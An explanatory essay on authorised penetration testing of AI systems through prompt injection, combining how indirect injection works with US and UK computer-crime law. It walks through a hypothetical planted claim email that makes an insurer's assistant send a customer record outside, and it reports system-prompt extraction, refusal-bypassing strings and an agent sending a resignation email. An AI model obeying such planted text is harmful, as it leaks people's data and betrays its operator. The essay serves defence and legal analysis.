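# Authorised security testing of AI systems through the data they read

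## How AI systems are attacked through the data they read

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions into text that an AI system will read, and the system follows them as though they came from the people it works for. The text can be in an email, a shared document or a web page, so the attacker doesn't need a password or have to break into the system. Organisations that run AI systems hire security testers to try the same attack first, with permission. The scope of that permission is harder to settle than in ordinary security testing, because an email that anyone is allowed to send to a public address could make the recipient's software leak a customer's file, which is not allowed.

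A data channel is any route by which a system takes in material it is designed to read, such as an inbox, a document store, a web page or a camera. The payload is the text, image or signal that a tester places in the channel.

### One stream of text

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to continue text, which it processes as tokens (words or fragments of words). An application built on an LLM, such as an email assistant, assembles the model's input in stages. The operator, the organisation that runs the application, writes standing instructions that describe the assistant's purpose, its tools and what it must never do. A user then types a request, and the application fetches the data needed to answer it, perhaps ten emails and a policy document. The application joins the instructions, request and data into one sequence of tokens and passes it to the model, which computes a likely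 next token, adds it to the end and repeats.

The model's output is also only text. If the operator has connected tools, the model can produce a short passage in an agreed format that names a tool and the inputs for it. The application recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the sequence, and the model continues from there.

Nothing in this loop enforces who is allowed to give the model instructions. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes everything as "glued together" into a single sequence before it reaches the model. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), arguing that inside the model there is no such thing as data or an instruction, only the next token. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. The recruiter's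 instruction and the candidate's CV arrive in the same prompt, so a line of hidden text in the CV can work as an instruction to approve the candidate.

Developers wrap retrieved text in tags to mark it, train models to prioritise the operator's instructions, and run detectors over incoming material. David C acknowledges that some of these measures make attacks harder. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark, and the model's tendency to prioritise the operator's instructions is learned in training, with no separate mechanism to enforce it.

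Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed-in values to the database separately, so that it never treats a value as a command. A language model's input, by contrast, has no separate slot for values. Filters that block known bad phrases do not solve this problem, because an attacker can always reword the attack.

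Whether an attack succeeds also depends partly on chance. A model may respond differently to the same input, so a payload that failed ten times may work on the eleventh try, even against the same defence.

### Direct and indirect injection

The earliest research studied direct prompt injection, in which a user types instructions into a language model to make it depart from what its operator intended. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) examined these attacks on GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model, and introduced a framework for composing attack prompts. It covered goal hijacking, which turns the model to a different task, and prompt leaking, which makes the model reveal the operator's hidden instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both.

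Three months later, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that an attacker places in material a language model later reads while working for someone else. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built themselves. An attacker could leave the payload on a web page for a search to retrieve, send it by email, or trick a user into pasting it in. A short payload could also contain an instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. They also described how an assistant that both reads and sends email could copy the injection into its outgoing messages and spread it to other people's systems like a computer worm, a risk that bears heavily on testing.

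The term "prompt injection" has no settled meaning. Willison reserves it for attacks that mix trusted and untrusted text, and calls it jailbreaking when someone talks a model directly into misbehaving. In *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a law firm's alert from July 2026, Bush and Gray use the term for both direct and indirect attacks, and consider indirect attacks more dangerous because they can reach a system the attacker never interacts with directly. The distinction matters greatly for permission, because a direct attacker is a user of the system and will usually have an account and have accepted terms, while an indirect attacker may have done neither.

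A related attack works through sensors. A small change to an image, or to an object such as a road sign, can lead a vision system to misclassify it. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 303*, made an early comparison between prompt injection and these altered images, but an altered road sign contains no instruction and works only by changing how the system interprets the scene.

### Whether the weakness can be removed

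Developers and public bodies have been fairly blunt about this. The best-known admission is in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), a post about the agent in the company's web browser. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to look for injections, and it retrained the agent against a new class of them that the attacker found. OpenAI wrote in the post that prompt injection, much like scams and social engineering on the web, is "unlikely to ever ...", and conceded that firm guarantees are hard to give. The company was promoting the product at the time, so it had little reason to exaggerate its flaws.

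Others had already reached similar conclusions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) called prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". David C saw a good chance that nobody will ever properly mitigate it the way developers mitigated SQL injection, and warned buyers about any product that claims to stop it.

Statements from 2026 do not reverse this. In March, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reported that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Such attacks are harder to filter because the payload can read like a plausible request from a colleague. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with partner agencies abroad, treats prompt injection as a problem that AI agents inherit from their underlying language models. According to CyberScoop,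 the agencies admit that the security field has not fully caught up with such agents. In June, Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes rankings of software weaknesses, had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI.

Training does help models resist prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes small models that researchers had hardened until off-the-shelf attacks almost never worked. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen as weak spots.

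These statements don't prove that a fix is impossible. They concern language models as developers now build them, and they rest on how those models process text and on a series of defences that only partly worked. OpenAI and David C also emphasise different responses. OpenAI puts much of its effort into finding attacks and training against them, with other safeguards around the model. David C wants designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to put the limits in ordinary software outside the model. He suggests that an LLM may be the wrong tool if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. On either view, the operator should already assume that some payload can steer the model, so the useful findings from a test are how far the payload got and what, if anything, stopped it.

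### One emailed claim, from arrival to wrong message

Suppose an insurer runs a claims assistant that reads emailed claims, a shared document store and web pages. It can also look up customer records and send email. The insurer is the operator, and an outside company, the model provider, owns the model. The whole system runs in a commercial cloud. The insurer hires a testing firm to find out whether an emailed claim can make the assistant send information to the wrong person.

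1. A tester writes to the public claims address about water damage in a kitchen. Lower down, the email contains the payload: a passage, worded like a routine note on claims handling, that asks for another customer's record to go to an outside address.
2. The mail server accepts the email. It carries no malware and comes from a real account.
3. A claims handler asks the assistant to summarise the morning's new claims. The application fetches the email and joins its text to the insurer's instructions and the handler's request.
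4. The payload now competes with everything else in the sequence, and on this run it prevails. The model's next output is a call to the customer-record tool. The application runs the look-up with the assistant's own valid credentials and adds the record to the sequence.
5. The model produces a call to the email tool, with the record in the body and the outside address as recipient. The application sends the message. The handler may still receive a perfectly good summary.

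No component failed, and every credential was genuine. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy: a program uses its high privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with an LLM they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

OpenAI's December post shows much the same sequence. Its automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply.

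A careful tester would target a fake customer record, which the insurer can create beforehand, rather than a real customer's. The fake record serves as a marker, which is a harmless unique string or fake record whose appearance proves that a payload worked. If it reaches the tester's mailbox, the whole chain has run. If it appears only in the look-up log, something stopped the chain between steps 4 and 5.

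### What data theft needs

The theft in this example requires three things, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An assistant with only two of these may still be fooled, but the attacker cannot use it to steal data, because no payload reaches the model, it has no private data to send, or it has no way to send it. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such flaws, and notes that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the model's outside communication, which left the model as easy to fool as before.

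Meta turned the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should have human supervision or some other reliable check. The last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers an agent that deletes a file or makes a payment without communicating externally.

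The insurer's assistant has all three, and none is easy to give up. Claims come from strangers, so the insurer cannot restrict the inbox to trusted senders. An assistant with no access to customer records could do little with a claim. Outgoing communication is also hard to restrict. Limiting email to customers' registered addresses would stop the message in step 5, but not an attacker who is a genuine policyholder and asks for a neighbour's file. Even if the insurer blocked email altogether, data could leak through the web, because the address of a page that the assistant requests can contain stolen data. Requiring a claims handler to approve each message helps only as long as the handler reads them, and Meta mentions the user who blindly confirms a warning.

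Other harms require fewer conditions. A payload that makes the assistant describe a doubtful claim as sound can cost the insurer money even if no data leaks, so testing only for leaks would miss it. Meta says its rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's response.

### Three permissions

A penetration test is an attempt, made with the owner's agreement, to get past a system's defences using an attacker's methods, in order to find weaknesses and show what they lead to. It differs from an attack because it is authorised, meaning that someone entitled to give permission has allowed stated acts on a stated system. The scope sets out in writing which channels, accounts, actions, effects and dates are allowed. A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that shields good-faith research from some kinds of legal action. It does not replace authorisation, because a promise binds only whoever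 made it and covers only the actions it names.

In a conventional test, these terms apply to an act of entry. The tester gets past a login page or a firewall, and the question is whether the owner allowed it. In indirect prompt injection, as Khanna observes in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, the injector never passes through an access control. They plant text in their own content, and the agent, which has proper credentials, reads the text and acts on it. Three questions about permission therefore have to replace the single question about entry.

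**Putting material into the channel.** The insurer invites the public to email claims, so the tester can reach the inbox as easily as any customer, but an invitation to send genuine claims does not obviously cover invented ones. To get a file into the document store, the tester needs somebody to grant an account or upload the file. The tester can publish web pages freely on their own site but has no right to alter anyone else's.

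Permission to email the insurer does not include permission to send emails that try to manipulate the assistant that reads them. The insurer can authorise this for its own systems, but the model and the cloud belong to other companies, which may have their own terms.

The insurer might welcome attempts to steer the assistant without authorising their effects, such as the customer-record tool opening real files or the email tool writing to real people. It can prevent some of these effects during the test, for example by diverting outgoing messages to a holding folder. Customers whose records the assistant opens and strangers who receive its messages have not agreed to the test.

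The tester needs all three answers before sending anything, because nobody can be sure in advance what the model will do with a payload or which systems will read it. If the insurer's mail system automatically forwards water-damage claims to an outside loss adjuster who also uses an AI assistant, the tester's email could also steer that assistant, whose owner has never heard of the test.

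## Checking the test against United States computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking in the United States. Congress wrote the first version in 1984 for computers that held government secrets or financial data, and in 1996 extended it to any "protected computer". That term includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers practically every machine on the internet, including the insurer's mail server and the cloud computers that run its claims assistant. Violating the Act is a crime, and victims can also sue, though they must usually show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

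Most of the Act concerns people who get into computers, which a tester who plants a payload in an email may never do. Two of its offences, taking information and causing damage, still matter to that tester.

### The information offence and the damage offence

Section 1030(a)(2)(C) makes it an offence to obtain information from a protected computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or intentionally exceeding authorised access. A person exceeds authorised access by using permitted access to obtain or alter information in the computer that they are not entitled to obtain or alter. The information doesn't have to be secret or valuable. The offence is ordinarily a misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony if the information is worth more than $5,000 or if the person acted for commercial advantage or private gain. Testing firms work for money, so a firm that went beyond its permission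 could not count on a misdemeanour charge.

The damage offence, section 1030(a)(5)(A), does not require unauthorised access. A person commits it by knowingly causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command and, as a result, intentionally causing damage without authorisation to a protected computer. The words "without authorisation" apply to the damage. Congress did require unauthorised access in the two neighbouring provisions, which cover damage that an intruder causes recklessly or without meaning to. It makes sense to leave access out of the intentional offence, because someone can damage a computer from outside by flooding a server with traffic or sending a virus for the recipient to open. A tester who emails the public claims address is also acting from outside. The email is plainly information, so there is no need to decide whether a passage addressed to a language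 model counts as a command.

The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Deleting a claim file, changing it or locking staff out of it is damage. A leak fits the definition poorly, because the insurer's file remains as complete and available as before. A federal trial court in Washington State held in Shurgard v. Safeguard (2000) that copying trade secrets could impair the integrity of data, but many later courts have refused to follow it.

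It is less clear whether steering an assistant impairs it. The payload does not change the model, and the next request starts with a fresh sequence of text. But for one run, the insurer's assistant followed a stranger's instructions, and a prosecutor could call that an impairment of the system's integrity. The argument is stronger if the payload remains in a shared document that the assistant will read again, or in the notes that some assistants keep between sessions.

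The Act also punishes attempts, so a payload that fails is not harmless in law merely because it failed.

### Whether a system built to read input has agreed to it

Testers sometimes argue that the operator has already given permission, because the inbox exists to receive email and the assistant exists to read it. On this view, the operator agreed to whatever followed when the assistant read the tester's email. American courts have accepted part of this argument.

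The most helpful case for the tester is Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union of North America (2011). A union in a dispute with a home builder organised thousands of phone calls and emails to the company's sales offices and executives, which filled voicemail and inboxes so that staff could not reach their ordinary messages. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the company's access claims. Pulte let the public call and write to it, so the union was authorised to use those lines, however many messages it sent and whatever they contained. But the court allowed the transmission claim to proceed, because sending so many messages that a company is less able to use its own systems causes damage, and Pulte had sufficiently alleged that the union intended this. The case was at an early stage, so the court decided only that the allegations, if true, would support that claim.

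Two other decisions bear on whether delivering a payload is unauthorised access. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarises *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* as holding that scraping publicly available data is not access without authorisation. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a suit filed in 2016, academic researchers planned to give employment websites false information, against the sites' terms of service, to test whether the sites discriminated by race and gender. A federal trial court in Washington, DC, concluded that merely breaking the terms of a consumer website is not a crime under the Act. An invented insurance claim resembles the false information in *Sandvig*, so the falsehood alone probably does not make the tester's email unauthorised access. Other laws, including those on insurance fraud, may still apply to someone who sends invented claims without the insurer's agreement.

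United States v. Morris (1991) supports the opposite conclusion. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It spread partly through a flaw in Sendmail, a program for receiving email from other machines. Morris had accounts on some of the network's computers, and he argued that he had at most exceeded his authorised access, which the provision of the Act he was charged under did not then punish. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld his conviction. It reasoned that he had not used Sendmail "in any way related to" its intended function, but had instead found a hole in it that let him into other people's computers.

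So the open mail system defeated the access claim against the union but did not protect Morris. The union sent ordinary emails, though too many of them, whereas Morris's transmission made the mail program run his code. An injected claim falls between the two. The assistant reads it as a claim, as it is meant to, but then does something for the sender that is outside a claims assistant's function. A court that followed Pulte closely would look at the fact that the address was open, while one that followed Morris would look at how the sender used it. Pulte also leaves room for a charge under the information offence, which the court did not consider. The access claims in Pulte rested on provisions that cover only people with no authorisation, while the information offence also covers people who exceed the authorisation they have.

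SQL injection shows the weakness in the consent argument most clearly, because the attacker types into a search box that is open to anyone. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) quotes Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of the Act, calling such attacks "unauthorized and illegal". A public search box does not give people permission to read the whole database, and by the same reasoning a public claims address does not give them permission to read other customers' files.

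The comparison with SQL injection is limited because an SQL attacker's text breaks out of the slot the developer made for it. A language model's input has no such slot, so the injected email stays where the developer put it. A defence lawyer could argue that the tester bypassed no barrier because the insurer hadn't set one. A prosecutor could reply that in both attacks the sender gets records that the system would have refused to give in response to a plain request.

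Lower courts now start from the test the Supreme Court set out in Van Buren v. United States (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia used his valid log-in to look up a licence plate in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database and his improper purpose did not change that. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, meaning that a person either can or cannot access a computer, or a certain area within it. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too.

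Anyone can send email to the insurer's assistant. The customer database is closed to the public, but the assistant can access it with its own credentials. The consent argument therefore covers getting the email delivered and read, but not access to the database. Nor does it apply to the damage offence, because agreeing to receive a message is not agreeing to damage that the message causes.

### What scholars make of injected prompts

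Kilovaty takes the firmest position, arguing that bypassing a code-based restriction through prompt injection is access without authorisation. He reads Van Buren as making authorisation depend on whether a technological gate blocks access, and he treats a model's built-in restrictions as such a gate. He sees little difference between stored and generated text, so in his view the attacker obtains information even if the model composes it on the spot. The wording of a prompt can also show intent. In his example, a model refuses to write a post encouraging drunk driving, then complies after researchers add a string of characters designed to defeat the refusal, which nobody would type by accident.

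Kilovaty also sets out the main difficulty. Kerr distinguishes real barriers from speed bumps, and only getting past a real barrier counts as a crime. A model's refusals are hard to place on that scale. They come from training and work most of the time, but a reworded request can get round them. Kilovaty concedes that courts may need an approach to authorisation that pays more attention to the user's state of mind and to what the model produced. His reading of Van Buren is also more confident than the decision allows, given the footnote.

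In all his examples, people type into a model themselves, and most of the examples concern dangerous content, such as malicious code. The insurer's case differs on both counts. Access controls on a customer database are much more likely to count as a real barrier than a model's refusal to write something, which helps his argument. But the tester sends an email rather than using the assistant, which weakens his argument, because the offence requires somebody to access a computer and it is not obvious that the tester did.

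*Ignore Safety Directions. Violating the CFAA?* (2024), by Kendra Albert, Jonathon Penney and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, centres on that problem. They find a reasonable case for liability but real doubt about it, especially for indirect injection, where an innocent user does the accessing. In the insurer's office, the claims handler sets off the look-up by asking the assistant for a summary. The handler is authorised to use the system and doesn't know what the email contains, and the tester may be doing nothing at the time.

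Prosecutors might get around this by using a general provision of federal criminal law, which treats a person who wilfully causes an act as the principal offender if the act would have been a crime had that person done it directly. Courts have used it against people who work through innocent intermediaries. It would have been an offence for the tester to log in and copy the neighbour's record, so arranging for the handler's assistant to copy it might be one too. It is uncertain how the provision applies when the intermediary is partly a person and partly a language model. The provision also applies only in criminal cases, so it would not help an insurer suing for its losses.

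Others see a gap in the statute. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo and colleagues, 2018) raised an early version of this concern, and Khanna's point that the injector never passes through an access control supports it. Stealing customer data with a planted email could fall outside the information offence if the injector did not access the database, and outside the damage offence if the leaked record is undamaged. Yet the damage offence would cover altering a single digit in the same record. Prosecutors could still use other statutes, such as the wire fraud statute, and a court might be reluctant to read the Act to exclude so obvious a theft.

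### Amazon v. Perplexity

*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* is the best recent evidence on who accesses a computer when an AI agent does the work. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where many technology companies are based, decided the case on 4 August 2026.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet that runs on the user's own computer. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can shop for the user. When the user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity, before and after the launch, that its agent was not allowed in the store. Perplexity did not make the browser identify the agent's activity to Amazon, which would have let Amazon block the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025,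 and in March 2026 a trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains one side until the case is decided.

The trial judge had followed an older decision, Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016). Power ran a service that gathered a person's social-media contacts in one place and, with its users' consent, caused promotional messages to go out on Facebook. The appeals court held Power liable for continuing after Facebook told it by letter to stop. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, describes the trial judge in Amazon's case as drawing the same sharp distinction between a user's consent and the platform's authorisation.

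On appeal, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction without deciding whether the access was authorised. It concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers. The offence applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, not a tool like the Assistant. Van Buren had described access as entering a computer system or part of it. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They received screenshots and sent back instructions, which did not by itself amount to entry. The judges did not consider themselves bound by Power Ventures on this point, because the court had only assumed access in that case.

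The judges supported their conclusion with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The rule also applies in civil suits under the Act, because the same words define the crime. The judges thought Amazon's reading would have greatly expanded an anti-hacking law and could have made ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity.

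The court deliberately kept its ruling narrow. It set no general rules for AI agents and left open claims under other kinds of law. It also did not decide whether Amazon's spending on detection and blocking counted as loss, or whether a company might itself gain access through the way it controls an agent. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) likewise stresses that the court considered whose technology did the accessing and set aside the more familiar question of authorisation. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court turned down Amazon's latest request on 10 September and left the ruling in place.

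Lawyers who welcomed the result have been cautious about how far it extends. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, calls it a better precedent than the one it replaced but notes that Power Ventures still stands. Eric Goldman, a professor of internet law who added comments to the post, expects courts to look closely at what the makers of agents do for their users. At some point the maker, rather than the user, becomes the one who acts, and he describes that line as undefined and currently invisible.

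The case involved no injected instructions, so applying it to them is inference. It could still help a tester, who could argue that their computer contacted the insurer's mail server but never the customer database, much as Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The tester could also argue that the assistant is a tool, that the claims handler was the person using it, and that the rule of lenity resolves ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused.

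The ruling can be read against the tester at least as easily. Amazon's customers got the shopping they had asked for, whereas the claims handler asked for a summary and did not want to send a neighbour's file to a stranger. If the agent is only a tool, whoever wrote the payload chose that look-up, and controlling somebody else's agent against its user's wishes is close to the question the court left undecided. The judges also relied on how different Perplexity's conduct was from hacking, and tricking a system into releasing another person's record is much closer to hacking. An unauthorised tester could therefore cite the ruling in their defence, but it offers very little protection.

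Liability under California's computer-crime law may be harder to avoid. The law defines access more broadly than the federal law does, and it applies to a person who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Amazon's claim under that law failed, like its federal claim, because the court saw the user as the person responsible. With an injected email, though, the tester is, on a natural reading, the person who causes the access.

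### The OpenEvidence suits and extracted prompts

Unlike Amazon's case, which concerned an agent that obeyed its user, a series of suits by OpenEvidence concerned people who allegedly typed hostile prompts. OpenEvidence runs an AI service that answers medical questions for healthcare professionals. In February 2025 it filed a complaint against Pathway Medical, a competitor, and Louis Mullie, one of Pathway's founders (OpenEvidence, 2025). The company accused them of trying for months to compromise its platform, including by prompting the model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

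The company sued a larger rival, Doximity, on 20 June 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Says Competitor Hacked Prompts to Steal Secrets*, the company alleged that Doximity executives posed as physicians and spent months sending malicious inputs to extract proprietary code and expose the model's knowledge base. Users had to register with a ten-digit number that a federal agency issues to healthcare providers. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* lists the federal statutes in the complaint: the CFAA, the Defend Trade Secrets Act and a copyright law that bars bypassing technical locks.

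The trade-secret claim matters to testers because they often try to extract system prompts. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if it has economic value from not being generally known and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Taking it is unlawful if the taker uses improper means, which include misrepresentation but exclude reverse engineering. An owner whose prompt any persistent user could extract may struggle to show reasonable measures. Questioning a product to learn how it works looks rather like reverse engineering, but posing as a doctor to get an account looks like misrepresentation. OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claims, so no court resolved these points in its case.

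In early 2026, Judge Richard Stearns of the federal court in Massachusetts let OpenEvidence go forward with claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access*. He also let Doximity pursue its counterclaims, which included false advertising and defamation.

The ruling carries limited weight for injection. Doximity had asked the judge to dismiss the claims, and at that stage a judge takes the alleged facts as true. The allegations also combined hostile prompts with false identities. Using a physician's credentials to get past a registration check is a familiar kind of unauthorised access, whatever the person types afterwards, so the ruling does not establish that a prompt alone breaks the Act. Everyone accused was also a direct user of the system, so the ruling does not address the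 difficulty about innocent users.

A fuller answer from these suits now looks unlikely. After Doximity bought Pathway, OpenEvidence dropped its separate suit against Pathway in October 2025, intending to press the same allegations in another case (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). That autumn it also settled a third suit, against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). Manganis (2026) reported in *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle* that OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the court on 15 October 2026 that they had reached a settlement in principle. If they complete it, the judge's early ruling will be the final one in the dispute, and as a trial judge's ruling it does not bind other courts.

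### The insurer's test under both offences

If the testing firm's email reaches the claims assistant and the payload works, the legal position depends on what the assistant then does and what the insurer has agreed to.

If the insurer has planted a fake customer record as a marker and the assistant emails it to the tester, the tester has obtained information from a protected computer. The information offence does not require the information to be true or private, so it does not matter that the customer is fictional. The insurer's permission takes the event outside the offence, and does so clearly if the written scope covers both looking up the fake record and emailing it. Nothing has been altered or made unavailable, so the damage offence probably does not apply.

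An outsider with no permission would have no fake record to target and might instead ask the assistant to repeat a harmless string in a reply. The string came from the outsider, so it is a stretch to say that they obtained it from the insurer. A prosecutor could argue that the outsider did obtain information about how the system behaves. The criminal case would be weak, but the insurer could still sue. Its security staff might spend a weekend investigating a suspected breach, and the Act counts the reasonable cost of responding to an offence as loss. The insurer would still have to prove a violation to recover that cost. The Justice Department's charging policy for good-faith research lowers the risk of prosecution but does not prevent such a suit.

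**A real record gets out.** If the sender had no permission, Kilovaty's theory is strongest for this outcome, because the record was behind a gate that was closed to the sender. The doubt about the innocent user also matters most here, because the case depends almost entirely on whether the sender or the claims handler accessed the database. The damage offence probably does not apply to a record that is still intact in the insurer's system.

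An insurer that allows the tester to retrieve real records has authorised that access for the purposes of the CFAA, although the customer has not agreed to it and privacy law still protects them. If the scope is limited to fake records, retrieving a real one falls outside it but is not automatically a crime. The information offence requires intentional access, so a tester who aimed at a fake record and received a real one because the model retrieved the wrong one has a good defence. That defence is much weaker if the tester sends the payload again, knowing what it can do.

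**A record is changed.** The assistant in the example can only look records up, so suppose the insurer has also given it a tool for correcting customers' contact details, and the payload makes it replace a policyholder's address. If an outsider intended this, the damage offence fits closely. The outsider knowingly transmitted information, which impaired the integrity of data, and nobody had authorised that impairment. It is no defence that the claims handler did the accessing, because the offence does not depend on who accessed anything. The information offence fits less well. Altering data can show that someone exceeded authorised access, but the prosecution must also prove that they obtained information.

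The hired tester needs permission that covers the damage as well as the transmission. A letter that allows the firm to send hostile emails to the assistant authorises the transmission, but the tester would have to infer that it also authorises a changed address. The insurer should state which records the assistant may change during the test, preferably all fake ones. If a real address changes by accident, the tester did not intend the damage, and a charge of intentional damage should fail. The related offences of reckless or unintended damage require unauthorised access, so permission to test the assistant matters there too, even if the letter does not mention changes to records.

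## Checking the test against the law of the UK, the EU and other countries

American lawyers argue about who "accesses" a computer when an AI assistant obeys a planted email, but British law leaves less room for that argument. Under section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person can commit an offence without entering a computer, by causing it to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data held in any computer. The intended access must be unauthorised, and the person must know that it is.

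### Causing a computer to perform a function

An emailed payload meets the first part of section 1 almost at once, because the mail server performs a function when it receives and stores the message. The rest depends on what the tester intended. The Act defines securing access broadly, to include altering, copying or using data, or having it output in any manner. When the insurer's assistant pastes a neighbour's record into an outgoing email, it copies and outputs the record.

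The offence is complete once the computer performs the function, if the sender has the required intent and knowledge. Sending a payload can therefore be a full offence even if the assistant ignores it, whereas American prosecutors would have to charge an attempt.

The claims handler's innocence also helps the tester less. Access is unauthorised if the accused has no right to control it and no consent to access "by him", so the handler's permission to open customer files does not cover the tester. A defence lawyer could still argue that the handler caused the look-up by asking for a summary. But in English criminal law, another person's act generally breaks the chain of causation only if it is free and informed, and the handler does not know about the payload. This reading is based on the law's wording, because no English court appears to have tried an injection case.

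Two other parts of the wording could apply to testers unexpectedly. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer or data, so it could cover someone who puts a payload on a web page and waits to see whose assistant picks it up. A person also "uses" a program by causing it to run, so making an assistant repeat a harmless string is arguably access to the assistant. Every customer who emails a claim also causes programs to run, so the difference must be whether the insurer consented to that kind of access.

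### Impairment and recklessness

Section 3 covers unauthorised acts in relation to a computer and carries a maximum sentence of ten years, compared with two for section 1. The person must know that the act is unauthorised, and must intend to impair the operation of a computer or program, hinder access to data, or impair the data's reliability. Temporary impairment counts, and recklessness about any of these results is enough in place of intent. In English criminal law, recklessness means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it, so a tester who never saw the risk wasn't reckless, even if harm was likely.

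A payload that makes the assistant replace a policyholder's address impairs the reliability of data. One that makes it describe a doubtful claim as sound probably does too, if the summary goes into the claim file. It is less certain that section 3 covers steering the assistant for a single run, but "impair the operation of any such program" describes this better than the American definition of damage does. A payload that only leaks data fits section 3 badly, but section 1 already covers it.

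Recklessness under section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act is a problem for injection testers. A tester who sends a payload to a stranger's assistant, knowing that it might change a record instead of reading one, has taken that risk. Unlike the American offence of reckless damage, section 3 does not require unauthorised access.

Section 3A also makes it an offence to supply an article, including data in electronic form, believing that it is likely to be used in one of these offences. A collection of working payloads could be such an article.

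The Act contains no defence for researchers. Prosecutors may choose not to charge a tester who had a good motive, but the law still requires consent. For section 1, consent must come from someone entitled to control access to the data or program, and for section 3, from someone who is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide what the tester may do to it. These may be different people when, for example, an insurer keeps its records on a cloud company's machines.

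### DPP v Lennon

The nearest British authority on consent to receive email is the High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). David Lennon was 16 when Domestic and General Group, an insurer, dismissed him in December 2003 after three months' work. On 30 January 2004 he started a program called Avalanche, set to send emails to the company until somebody stopped it. Most of them gave Betty Rhodes, the human resources manager, as the sender, and each was copied to a list of other employees, which added to the traffic. Near the end he changed the sender address to get past attempts to block the emails, and in the last one he told Rhodes that "it won't stop".

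Staff arrived on Monday 2 February and eventually stopped the emails. The servers had received about 5 million by one estimate in the judgment, but half a million according to other passages. Lennon admitted sending them. He told the police he had wanted to cause a "bit of a mess up" and had not thought it criminal.

Prosecutors charged him under an earlier version of section 3, which punished unauthorised modification of a computer's contents. An arriving email adds data to the server, so it counted as a modification. For the sake of argument, the defence accepted that the rest of the case could stand in law and disputed only whether the modification was unauthorised. The defence argued that a mail server exists to receive mail, and that the company had therefore agreed to let people add emails to it.

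In November 2005 a district judge at Wimbledon youth court accepted this and ruled that Lennon had no case to answer. He thought that Parliament had aimed section 3 at viruses and similar material, not at emails, and that the company had authorised each message by setting up its servers to receive it. According to *Denial of Service Attacks and Computer Misuse* (2006), published by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the judge also relied on the fact that no particular number of emails turned an authorised message into an unauthorised one.

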